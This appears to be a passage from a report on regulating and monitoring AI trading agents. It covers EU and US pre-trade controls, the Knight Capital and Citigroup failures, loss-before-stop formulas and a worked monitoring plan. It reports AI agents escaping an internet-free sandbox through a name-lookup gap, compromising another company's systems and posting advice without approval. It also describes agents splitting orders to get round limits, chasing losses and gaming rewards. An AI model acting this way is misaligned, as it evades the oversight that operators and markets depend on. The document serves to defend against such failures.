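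Firms must also set market and credit risk limits that reflect their capital, strategy and risk tolerance, and adjust them as prices and liquidity change. ESMA says firms should also consider volatility when they set their blocks. Following this advice could have limited the damage from a fault that Barton and colleagues found in their trading agents, which kept the same leverage in calm and volatile markets. A leverage cap that falls as volatility rises would stop this behaviour, which a fixed cap of five times leverage permits.

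A firm may override these checks only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management function has verified the blocked order and a designated person has authorised it. An agent that could release its own blocked orders would defeat this procedure.

The American rule is shorter and leaves more of the design to the firm. The firm's controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the whole firm. The firm-wide threshold matters because ten agents that each stay within a $1 million limit can together expose the firm to $10 million. The controls must also reject orders with inappropriate prices or sizes and orders that look like duplicates. The EU list has no separate check for duplicates, although a throttle or message limit would catch some of them.

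The American rule also puts the financial controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent cannot change them, however it is trained or prompted.

### Alerts, surveillance and the kill function

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading while it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must do this monitoring. This independence is at least as useful when the algorithm is an AI agent, because a trader whose bonus depends on the agent's profits may be slow to question how it earns them.

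The monitoring system must produce real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. An algorithm that sends 20 orders a second can send 100 in that time, so alerts can't replace limits. Five seconds is ample for an agent that trades every fifteen minutes.

The deadline covers only the time between an event and its alert. The CUSUM described earlier can meet it and still take two days to detect loss chasing. If the "relevant event" is the moment the CUSUM crosses its threshold, the firm complies by sending the alert within five seconds of the crossing. The regulation does not limit the detection delay before that.

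Firms also need an automated system that looks for market manipulation. Its alerts may come as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if people do part of the work. At least once a year, the firm must review whether the system's settings are still adequate, including how well they limit false alerts and missed cases.

Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at any or all venues. To use it selectively, staff must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. If five agents share one identifier and one of them is faulty, staff can't cancel its orders without also cancelling those of the other four.

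Cancelling an agent's orders may not stop it from trading, because it may treat the cancellation as a failed call and submit the order again. Cancellation also leaves any positions the agent has already opened. RTS 6 has separate requirements for shutting down an algorithm and for managing outstanding orders and positions. The command that cancels an agent's orders should also make the gateway refuse new ones.

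The American rule names neither a kill function nor a number of seconds. It requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of executed trades.

### Checks after the trade and every year

After a trade, an EU firm must continuously assess its market and credit risk. It must also reconcile its own electronic logs with information from venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time if they supply it in real time. For derivatives, it needs limits on its long and short positions and on each strategy's overall position. If one of these controls is triggered, the firm may have to adjust the algorithm, shut it down or withdraw from the market in an orderly way.

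These checks give the operator of a reward-driven agent an independent measure of the agent's results with little extra work, because the exposure calculation includes any losing positions the agent has kept open. However, no article requires the firm to compare that exposure with the agent's reward.

Once a year, the firm must assess all its trading algorithms, its approval process and its emergency arrangements. The risk management function writes a validation report. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies.

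The yearly assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test shows whether the systems can handle the load, but it reveals little about whether an agent would start doubling its positions in a crash, which the firm has to test separately. RTS 6 also requires a firm's development and testing methods to ensure that its algorithms keep working effectively in stressed markets and don't behave in unintended ways.

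In the United States, a broker must review how well its controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

The market access rule already applied to Knight Capital, an American broker, when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

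The router divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the market. Knight had written new code for the router and reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server, the flag activated Power Peg. The function kept sending child orders after the parent order had been filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and hadn't retested what remained.

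In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, which are bets on a fall in price. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10.2 million for each minute of trading.

Staff had a chance to prevent it before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. A five-second deadline would have made no difference here, because the messages already went out in real time but nobody had a duty to act on them.

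The most important missing control was an automatic check at the point where orders left the router. The SEC gives the example of comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. Knight had a cap on order prices, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected this limit to the router. At an even pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the orders within the first second, whereas an alert after five seconds would have come when the position was about $12 million.

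The tool that staff used to watch positions produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router was still connected to the market, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

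Knight's yearly review offered little protection because the firm only listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, it had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to produce real quotes. It fixed that fault but didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. An operator that responds to an agent's misbehaviour by adding one sentence to the prompt may be making the same mistake.

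### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London broker had many of the controls that Knight lacked, including limits that blocked orders automatically. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that amount into the field for the number of units. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

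| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Seven orders blocked in the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| 242 orders suspended while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion | About $26 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after entering the basket. Several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

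A hard block is a limit that a trader can't override, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The order system showed both kinds in one pop-up window that listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks without realising the mistake, then clicked "OK" on a final window that gave the total as about $196 billion.

The main missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used since May 2013. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, but stocks in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion each, compared with about $166,000 in the intended basket, so many could pass. Citigroup later cut the per-stock limit to $250 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other British regulator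 involved.

A control that suspended orders during execution was also too loose. Citigroup had relaxed it when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, then failed to review whether it was still effective. An operator that widens an agent's limits for an unusual market should set a date when the old limits return unless someone renews the exception.

Real-time monitoring didn't find the error either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to react to 284 alerts. A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied. A monitor may have a low false-alarm rate because it discards the alerts that matter, so a firm should test what its filters remove.

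The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time. A test that sent an oversized basket of orders through all of them could have exposed the gaps. The equivalent test for an agent is to send a prohibited order from the model through the gateway to a simulated broker, and to check at each point what stops it and who receives an alert.

Neither case involved a learning agent. Knight's router ran fixed code, and at Citigroup a conventional algorithm carried out a person's typing error. The two cases are strong evidence for enforcing limits and making clear who must respond to an alert, but they don't show whether the same controls would detect an agent that chases losses or games its reward.

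### ESMA's 2026 briefing on blocks, testing and AI

ESMA published its briefing on 26 February 2026, after reviewing firms' pre-trade controls. The review followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, in which some of Citigroup's mistaken orders were executed. Most firms had controls, but they set and governed them in widely different ways, not always robustly. The briefing is non-binding, but it explains how ESMA thinks supervisors should apply rules that bind firms.

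Under the briefing's reading of RTS 6, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended. A temporary stop that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Traders also shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. When an algorithm splits a large order, the firm must apply its size limits to both the original order and the pieces.

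Soft blocks should trigger at lower thresholds and alert both the trader and the staff who monitor in real time. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order's details. This should slow down a person who is clicking through warnings, but not an agent, which can re-enter the details in its next call. For an agent, a soft block should hold the order until a person responds, and the monitor should count how often the agent triggers one.

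A firm must retest an algorithm after every material change, which the briefing defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The table lists the types of change for which ESMA suggests considering a new test, and the right-hand column applies them to a language-model agent.

| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
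| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | A rewritten prompt |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, splitting or routing | A new tool for placing orders |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Permission to trade options as well as shares |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic or alert triggers | A higher order limit in the gateway |
| External dependencies | A new supplier or data feed | A new model version from the provider |
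| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining a machine-learning component | Weights updated from live feedback |

Continuous learning makes these requirements hard to meet. If a firm updated a trading agent as often as Cursor can update its coding model, and each version counted as a substantial update, the firm would have to test about 34 versions a week and have a designated person authorise each one.

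Small changes can also add up. If a firm recalibrates an agent ten times and each change raises its average order by 4 per cent, the average ends up 48 per cent higher, although no single change looks material. ESMA tells firms to manage this risk. A simple way to do so is to compare the agent with a frozen baseline from its last approval.

An agent can also change without anyone modifying it, for example by saving a lesson from a bad trade in its memory. ESMA's examples don't clearly cover this. The firm could run the agent with its current memory on the same saved inputs every week, and treat a large shift in its orders as a material change.

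ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI, but it asks supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their yearly assessments. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Replaying a decision with one fact changed gives better evidence of this than asking the agent for its reasons, which is a weak method. If an agent orders $40,000 of shares after a loss but only $10,000 when the loss is removed from its history, the firm can say with some confidence that the loss affected the size of the order.

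### Bank models and the revised American guidance

A bank that uses a model to estimate whether borrowers will repay may have to wait years for the results, longer than a trading firm would. From 2011, American supervisors' main guidance on such models was a letter called SR 11-7. It described validation as an examination of a model's design, together with ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

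Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still works as expected when products, customers or markets change. Suppose 10 per cent of a bank's applicants were self-employed when it built its credit model, and 30 per cent are now. The bank can see this change immediately and check the model's estimates for that group before any of the new borrowers default.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 17, so 390 defaults would be more than five standard deviations above that. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the bank would also compare the result with defaults at similar banks before deciding that the model was wrong.

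On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Like SR 11-7, it covers ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis and the examination of a model's design. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning objective criticism by independent experts with enough influence to bring about changes. If a model's performance moves outside the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. These principles also apply to models bought from other companies.

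The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, how often a bank monitors a model depends on the model, its importance and the availability of new data. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover. AI models that are neither generative nor agentic remain in scope.

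The guidance can cover only part of a single lending decision. Suppose a statistical model estimates a 6 per cent chance of default, a language-model agent reads the estimate and the application and recommends a loan, and a fixed rule rejects any loan above $50,000. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the agent. It also doesn't cover the fixed rule, because it excludes simple rule-based software. A bank that monitored only the statistical model could confirm that its estimates were accurate but miss that the agent was ignoring them.

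The bank would do better to apply outcomes analysis to the whole decision. It could compare the default rate of loans the agent recommended with that of loans the statistical model alone would have approved. The bank can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so this comparison is incomplete unless the bank also approves a small random sample of borderline cases.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

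The EU AI Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use but not algorithmic trading, although ESMA notes that the list is reviewed every year. A trading agent meant to interact directly with the public, for example by taking instructions in a chat, may still have to meet the Act's transparency requirements.

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The firm that uses the system must also monitor it, and a bank can meet this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The Act as amended in July 2026 sets the starting dates for these duties.

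### Behaviour that stays inside every limit

The trading rules that suit language-model agents best are those that don't depend on how the agent chose an order, such as size limits, kill functions, order identifiers, reconciliation and records of who approved each change. A size limit, for example, works the same way whether the order came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a human trader. A firm should apply all of these controls to its agents and record changes to prompts as software changes.

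Each limit applies to a single order or a total, so it can miss compulsive behaviour, which depends on how one action relates to the next. Suppose an agent has a $100,000 account, and the gateway gives a soft warning for orders above $35,000 and blocks those above $50,000. Each position loses 4 per cent and closes before the next order.

| Order | Value | Loss | Gateway's response |
|---|---|---|---|
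| 1 | $5,000 | $200 | None |
| 2 | $10,000 | $400 | None |
| 3 | $20,000 | $800 | None |
| 4 | $40,000 | $1,600 | Soft warning |
| 5 | $80,000 | – | Hard block |

The limits work, since the agent loses 3 per cent of the account and can't place the most dangerous order. But its pattern of raising orders after losses is visible from the second order, two orders before the first warning. If the agent did this after every loss but kept each order at or below $30,000, it would trigger neither the warning nor the block, and could continue for weeks. Lowering the limits would also stop the large orders that the firm wants the agent to place for good reasons.

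The rules are weaker still against an agent that does too little. A trading agent might pass up most opportunities to keep its percentage of winning trades high. It would send few orders, take little risk and disturb no market, so it would do well in most of the checks, which are meant to protect markets and keep firms solvent. The rules largely leave it to the firm to make sure an agent does its job properly.

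Yearly reviews are also too infrequent for agents whose models, prompts and memories change within weeks. A firm can use these reviews to check whether its monitoring works, but it needs the monitoring to find changes between reviews.

RTS 6 allows for behavioural measurements. Article 16 requires alerts that help staff identify "unanticipated trading activities", and it doesn't confine these to breaches of limits. A firm could reasonably count a rise in order size after losses as unanticipated if it had written down, before deployment, how the agent should respond to a loss. Otherwise, monitoring staff could compare the agent's orders only with the limits.

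## Responding to alarms and testing the monitoring

An alert about a trading agent's behaviour doesn't reduce losses until a person or a program acts on it. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI received an alert quickly but took much longer to act on it. During training, one of its models had to identify the author of a blog post in an environment that should have had no internet access. When its search tools returned nothing useful, the model found a gap in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to question a public chatbot.

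According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic stop failed, and staff were confused about whether to stop the run. Someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

Detection took 12 of the 164 minutes between the first reply and the stop, and the response took the other 152. No money was at stake in this training run, but a deployed trading agent could have kept losing money throughout.

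### The loss before a stop

An operator can estimate the cost of such delays with a simple formula:

L = r × (D + R)

Here L is the expected loss before the agent stops, r is the loss rate, D is the detection delay and R is the response time, measured from the alarm until the loss stops growing. If a trading agent loses $400 a minute, the expected loss with OpenAI's times is $400 × (12 + 152) = $65,600. An automatic stop when the alert fires would limit it to $4,800.

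If the operator decides on the largest loss it will accept, the formula gives the longest response time it can allow:

R_max = L_max/r − D

The table uses an acceptable loss of $10,000 and invented loss rates.

| Problem | Loss rate | Detection delay | Longest response time | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large order in a thin market | $20,000 a minute | 1 minute | None: the loss reaches $20,000 before the alarm | Hard limit before the order |
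| Stream of duplicate orders | $3,000 a minute | 1 minute | 2.3 minutes | Automatic block |
| Raised stakes after losses | $400 a minute | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Automatic tightening, then a person |
| Excessive trading costs | $1,000 a day | 1 day | 9 days | A person |
| Slow gaming of the reward | $200 a day | 5 days | 45 days | A person |

An officer who always answers within five minutes could handle the raised stakes without automatic help. But if one alert in ten waits an hour, the occasional loss is unacceptable even though the average response time looks fine. The operator should therefore use a slow but realistic response time in the formula, such as the time that only one response in twenty exceeds.

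The formula also assumes a steady loss rate, which is too optimistic for an agent that keeps doubling its stakes. At $400 a minute, an agent loses $12,000 in half an hour. If that rate doubles every ten minutes, it loses $4,000, then $8,000, then $16,000, for a total of $28,000.

The formula supports using both constraints and monitoring. No alarm is fast enough to stop the very large order, but a size limit wouldn't stop an agent from slowly gaming its reward. Some people argue that operators should constrain agents instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, reply that constraints alone assume an operator can predict the failures.

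### Detection times in practice

Public evidence on how quickly organisations notice agent misbehaviour comes mostly from security incidents. OpenAI's agents compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI then said it would use significantly more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning so that it could intervene more quickly. The September alert came within minutes, but the two incidents were too different for a comparison to show how much detection had improved.

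Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that in March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect advice on an internal forum without its user's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave engineers unauthorised access to sensitive data for almost two hours. The agent made no technical changes itself, so a monitor that checked only for those would have missed the incident.

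Reviewing sessions only after they end can delay alerts by a long time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checks each session within 30 minutes after it ends. If a four-hour session goes wrong at the start, the alert may come four and a half hours after the problem began. A trading agent also needs checks during the session.

The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 and found a median of 70 days from the agent's first harmful action to disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. A company may have known about the problem from the first day, so this figure does not measure how long detection took.

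Surveys suggest that many organisations would be slow to investigate. TechFinitive's *AI moves in milliseconds, rendering check-the-box security audits useless* cites figures from the software company Pathlock that only 13 per cent of organisations could investigate a questionable AI action in real time, 18 per cent could finish within hours, and nearly a quarter could not investigate reliably. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the impact within minutes. Both companies sell related products, and neither company's figures come from timing real responses.

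### The steps of a response

Each step in the table restricts the agent more than the one before, so the operator needs stronger evidence to justify it.

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | May a machine act alone? | What must happen before the agent returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the full trace | Any warning sign | Yes | Nothing |
| Notify the owner | A metric crosses its threshold | Yes | The owner writes down why the alert is closed |
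| Tighten limits | A fast rule triggers, even if the alert may be false | Yes | A person reads the trace and restores the limits |
| Block new risk | The agent breaches a loss limit or gets round another limit | Yes | Staff find the cause and test the repair |
| Close positions | Holding them is likely to cost more than selling | Only under a plan written in advance, for assets that are easy to sell | Staff match the account to the broker's records, then restart with small limits |
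| Return to an earlier version | The old version behaves better on the same inputs | Only if the agent holds no positions | The new version goes through approval again |

A block on new risk must still allow orders that reduce positions, and it must leave stop-loss orders in place. A kill function that cancels every open order also cancels the stop-loss orders, leaving the positions unprotected.

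Closing an agent's positions after an alarm can enlarge the loss. Suppose an agent holds $250,000 of thinly traded shares. Selling them all within a minute might push the price down and cost 1.5 per cent, or $3,750, while selling over 40 minutes might cost 0.3 per cent, or $750. The slower sale leaves the operator exposed to price changes for longer, but a fast sale can trigger stop-losses on the agent's remaining shares, which pushes the price down further. Closing several agents' positions in the same shares at once makes the fall worse.

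To decide whether a machine should act before a person has looked, the operator can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, R the time a person would need to respond, and C the cost of acting unnecessarily. Acting at once is cheaper on average if

p × r × R > (1 − p) × C

Suppose 10 per cent of alerts are real, the agent loses $400 a minute when one is, and a person needs 15 minutes to respond. Waiting for a person then costs an average of 0.1 × 15 × $400 = $600 per alert. If an unnecessary block on new orders costs $50 in missed profit, blocking at every alert costs an average of $45 in false alarms, so the machine should block without waiting. An unnecessary sale of the shares would cost $3,750, or an average of $3,375 per alert, so the sale should wait for a person unless the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 38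 per cent. Blocking new orders also tends to reduce the loss rate, which strengthens the case for waiting before a sale.

If the agent keeps trying to get round a block, the operator can revoke its access to the broker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking short-lived credentials while preserving the session's state. If staff delete the session instead, they lose the inputs they need to reproduce the problem.

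Returning to an earlier version of the model doesn't remove what the agent has written in its memory. If the old version reads a note about recovering today's losses, it may start chasing them too. Staff should restore the memory from before the incident and use replay to check that the old version behaves better. According to a press release carried by AAP, only 30 per cent of organisations had robust, tested ways to roll back an agent's harmful actions. An executed trade is even harder to undo, because the operator has to trade again at the current price.

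### Matching the effort to the agent

Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, recommends matching the strength of monitoring to the stakes (the possible consequences of a failure), reversibility (how easily someone can correct the failure), and affordances (what the agent's design enables it to do). The report uses levels of autonomy separately, to decide which agents need real-time detection.

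A trading agent would need strong monitoring on all three factors. It can lose a large sum, the report lists financial transactions among its examples of irreversible actions, and the agent may have a lasting memory and choose its own tools. The stakes are lower for an agent that drafts a market summary for an editor, who can correct mistakes before publication. Reviewing a daily sample of its work may be enough.

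The report gives no numerical thresholds, but its factors fit the loss formula. Higher stakes raise r. Greater reversibility makes less of the loss permanent. More affordances can lengthen D, because failures become subtler and can spread across several steps. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checking before actions, during execution and across steps, and having the monitor either halt the agent or pass the case to a person.

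Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so it makes sense to concentrate it on the activity that looks riskiest. Srikumar and Nguyen say that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the small share that looked risky.

### A worked plan for a $1 million agent

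This plan is an illustration with invented thresholds. A language-model agent manages $1 million in shares with the instruction to maximise return. It makes decisions every five minutes and sees its realised profit. It never sees the independent outcome, which is the broker's valuation of the account minus the return on a comparable passive portfolio. The instruction doesn't limit risk, so the gateway between the agent and the broker enforces risk limits.

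| Metric | Window | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at risk | Every order | $10,000 per order or $30,000 in total | Duty risk officer | Gateway reduces or refuses the order |
| Identical orders | 60 seconds | Second identical order | Duty trader | Gateway holds the order until the trader confirms it |
| Rise in stakes after losses | 60 minutes | Requested risk more than 3 times its level before the first loss | Duty risk officer | Gateway cuts the order limit to the earlier level and alerts the officer |
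| Fall from the day's high | Since the market opened, updated every minute | 1%, then 2% | Duty risk officer | Alert at 1%; gateway blocks new risk at 2% |
| Continuation | While a block is in force | Third attempt to add risk | Duty risk officer | Gateway revokes the agent's access to the broker |
| Loss-chasing CUSUM | Since the last approval | 6.91 | Monitoring analyst | Analyst reads the traces by the next trading day |
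| Reward–outcome gap | One week | 3 baseline standard deviations | Monitoring analyst | Analyst reads the sessions with the largest gaps within two days |
| Order size on replay | 50 saved inputs, every week | Average or spread changes by 25% | Agent's engineer | Engineer explains the change before anyone raises a limit |

The rule on stakes is for sharp escalation within an afternoon, and the CUSUM is for smaller increases that recur over several days.

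### One bad afternoon

In this example, the agent's account starts the afternoon at its high for the day. Trading costs are ignored until the final sale.

| Time | What happens | Account value |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The agent buys shares, putting $2,000 at risk. | $1,000,000 |
| 13:10 | The position hits its stop-loss. The agent requests an order with $4,000 at risk, which the gateway allows. | $998,000 |
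| 13:20 | The second position hits its stop-loss. The agent requests $8,000 at risk, four times the original level. The gateway cuts the order limit to $2,000, reduces the order to fit and alerts the risk officer. | $994,000 |
| 13:22 | The officer acknowledges the alert and opens the trace. | $994,000 |
| 13:25 | The agent sends four more orders, each with $2,000 at risk, in similar shares. The gateway allows them all. | $994,000 |
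| 13:29 | The officer sees that the agent has got round the order limit and blocks new risk. | $992,500 |
| 13:30 | The agent tries to buy more, and the gateway refuses. | $992,500 |
| 13:35 | The agent tries again. The account is now more than 1 per cent below its high, so the monitor adds a second alert to the same incident. | $989,500 |
| 13:40 | The agent makes a third attempt, and the gateway revokes its access to the broker. The officer starts selling the positions gradually. | $989,500 |
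| 14:20 | The officer sells the last shares. | $988,500 |

At 13:29 the agent holds five positions, each bought for $50,000 with a stop-loss 4 per cent lower. The officer sells them over 40 minutes, reducing each stop-loss order as its position shrinks. The average sale price, after costs, is 2.2 per cent below the purchase price, so the five positions lose $5,500. The total loss for the afternoon is $11,500.

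Without the rule on stakes, the agent could have put $8,000 at risk at 13:20 and $10,000 at 13:30. If both positions had hit their stops, the total loss would have been $24,000. The CUSUM wouldn't have helped that afternoon because, starting from zero, it would have reached only 1.83 after the two increases.

The example also shows a mistake in the plan. The gateway tightened the limit on each order but left the $30,000 limit on total risk unchanged, so the agent could split its request. If the gateway had also capped total new risk at $2,000, the four orders at 13:25 would have failed. At the same prices, the loss would have been $7,100.

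Before the agent returns, staff restore its earlier memory and replay the decisions at 13:10 and 13:20 many times. They also change the plan so that the gateway tightens both limits together. If the agent still raises its stakes on replay, they change its instruction or model and test again. The agent then restarts with $100,000.

### Testing the monitoring

The operator can run old logs through the alarms to estimate how many alerts each metric produces and how long it takes to catch known failures. They should count only the first alarm in each episode, because a real alarm would have changed the agent's later actions and the rest of the log doesn't show what would have happened.

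Planted episodes test the monitoring on cases that the old logs don't contain. To test the detector, an analyst can edit a normal session so that the agent doubles its stakes after each loss. A scripted agent can test the full response by sending the same orders through the gateway to a simulated broker while the staff on duty believe the alert is real. A hidden label lets the analyst remove the test data from the baselines afterwards.

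Suppose the monitoring catches 18 of 20 planted episodes, or 90 per cent. A 95 per cent interval for the true detection rate, using Wilson's formula, is

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here q = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, which gives an interval of about 70 to 97 per cent. At the lower end, the monitoring would miss about three episodes in ten. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85 to 93 per cent, provided the episodes were independent and not minor variations of a few scripts.

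The interval applies only to episodes like the planted ones, and real failures may be harder to catch. A person who knows that the alarm goes off when stakes double will tend to plant episodes in which stakes double. It is better to have someone who hasn't seen the thresholds plant the episodes, include copies of real failures, and vary the strength of the planted behaviour. The operator should report results separately for each strength, because the monitoring might catch every episode in which stakes double but only a third of those in which they rise by 20 per cent.

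Reviewing sessions that raised no alert gives a more realistic check. Suppose that in one month an operator's agents produce 1,000 sessions without an alert and 8 flagged sessions that prove to be real failures. A reviewer reads 100 of the unflagged sessions at random and finds one failure. The best estimate is that the monitoring missed 10 failures and caught 8, a detection rate of 44 per cent, far below the 90 per cent for planted episodes. But one failure in 100 is weak evidence, and the number missed could be anything from 1 to about 54.

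Mixing flagged and unflagged sessions without labels keeps the reviewer from expecting the unflagged ones to be fine. When an agent deals with users, their reactions can also point to sessions worth reading. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unexpected failures from how users respond. Sessions found this way should supplement the random sample, since some users won't notice a failure.

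Finally, staff need to rehearse stopping the agent. They should record the time from the alert to acknowledgement, to the decision, and to the broker's confirmation that no unwanted orders remain. A single label such as "responded" is inadequate because it can hide a long delay. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that the reviewer acknowledged the September alert within three minutes, but it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run. A rehearsal should include a failed automatic stop and an officer who doesn't answer.

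An automated response still takes time. *AIR* (2026), which tests a system for handling agents' incidents automatically, separately times the check, the response and the creation of a new preventive rule. The check took only a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containing and repairing the damage typically took about as long as the agent's own work.

### Alert fatigue and ownership

A risk officer who receives 40 alerts in a day and spends 10 minutes investigating each will need 6 hours and 40 minutes. If only two are real, the officer will be tempted to close alerts without opening the trace. In cybersecurity, where analysts can face thousands of alerts a day, Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71 per cent of security operations staff experience burnout.

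The operator can set an alert budget based on how many cases staff can properly investigate. The monitor should group alerts with the same cause, as the plan does at 13:35. To check whether people are still investigating, a manager can track how long they take to acknowledge alerts, how many they close within a minute, and how they handle planted ones. If alerts exceed the budget, the operator needs better detectors, more staff or tighter hard limits. Raising the thresholds also reduces alerts, but the operator should first repeat the planted episodes to see which failures the monitor would then miss.

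Each alert needs one owner on duty and a deputy. Attendees at the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly, and Rao and colleagues list responsibility for monitoring among the open questions. A firm can settle both for its own agents before release. In the worked plan, the system could call the deputy if the officer doesn't acknowledge an alert within 3 minutes, and block new risk if neither has decided what to do within 10 minutes. Blocking by default would have limited the effect of the kind of confusion that delayed OpenAI in September.

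The officer must be able to stop the agent without asking its trader or developer for permission. Managers shouldn't punish a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because the officer would then wait longer next time. Restarting the agent is less urgent, so it can require a second person's approval.

Many organisations don't automatically stop an agent that exceeds its authority. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by The Paypers, 38 per cent required human approval, 24 per cent required a log entry and only 11 per cent automatically blocked the action. Requiring approval before an action can prevent a loss if the reviewer has time to read the request, but a log entry can't limit the loss until someone reads it.

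### Re-approval after a change

A change to the agent can make its monitoring unreliable even if the agent still performs well. The operator should therefore re-approve the agent and its monitoring together.

| Change | What may no longer be reliable | Work before full use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All behavioural baselines, and the error rates of any model monitor | Replay saved inputs, repeat the planted episodes and collect new baselines with small limits |
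| Prompt | Baselines for stakes, actions and refusals | Replay saved inputs and repeat the planted episodes |
| Reward | The reward–outcome gap | Build a new reward baseline and confirm that the agent isn't optimising the independent outcome |
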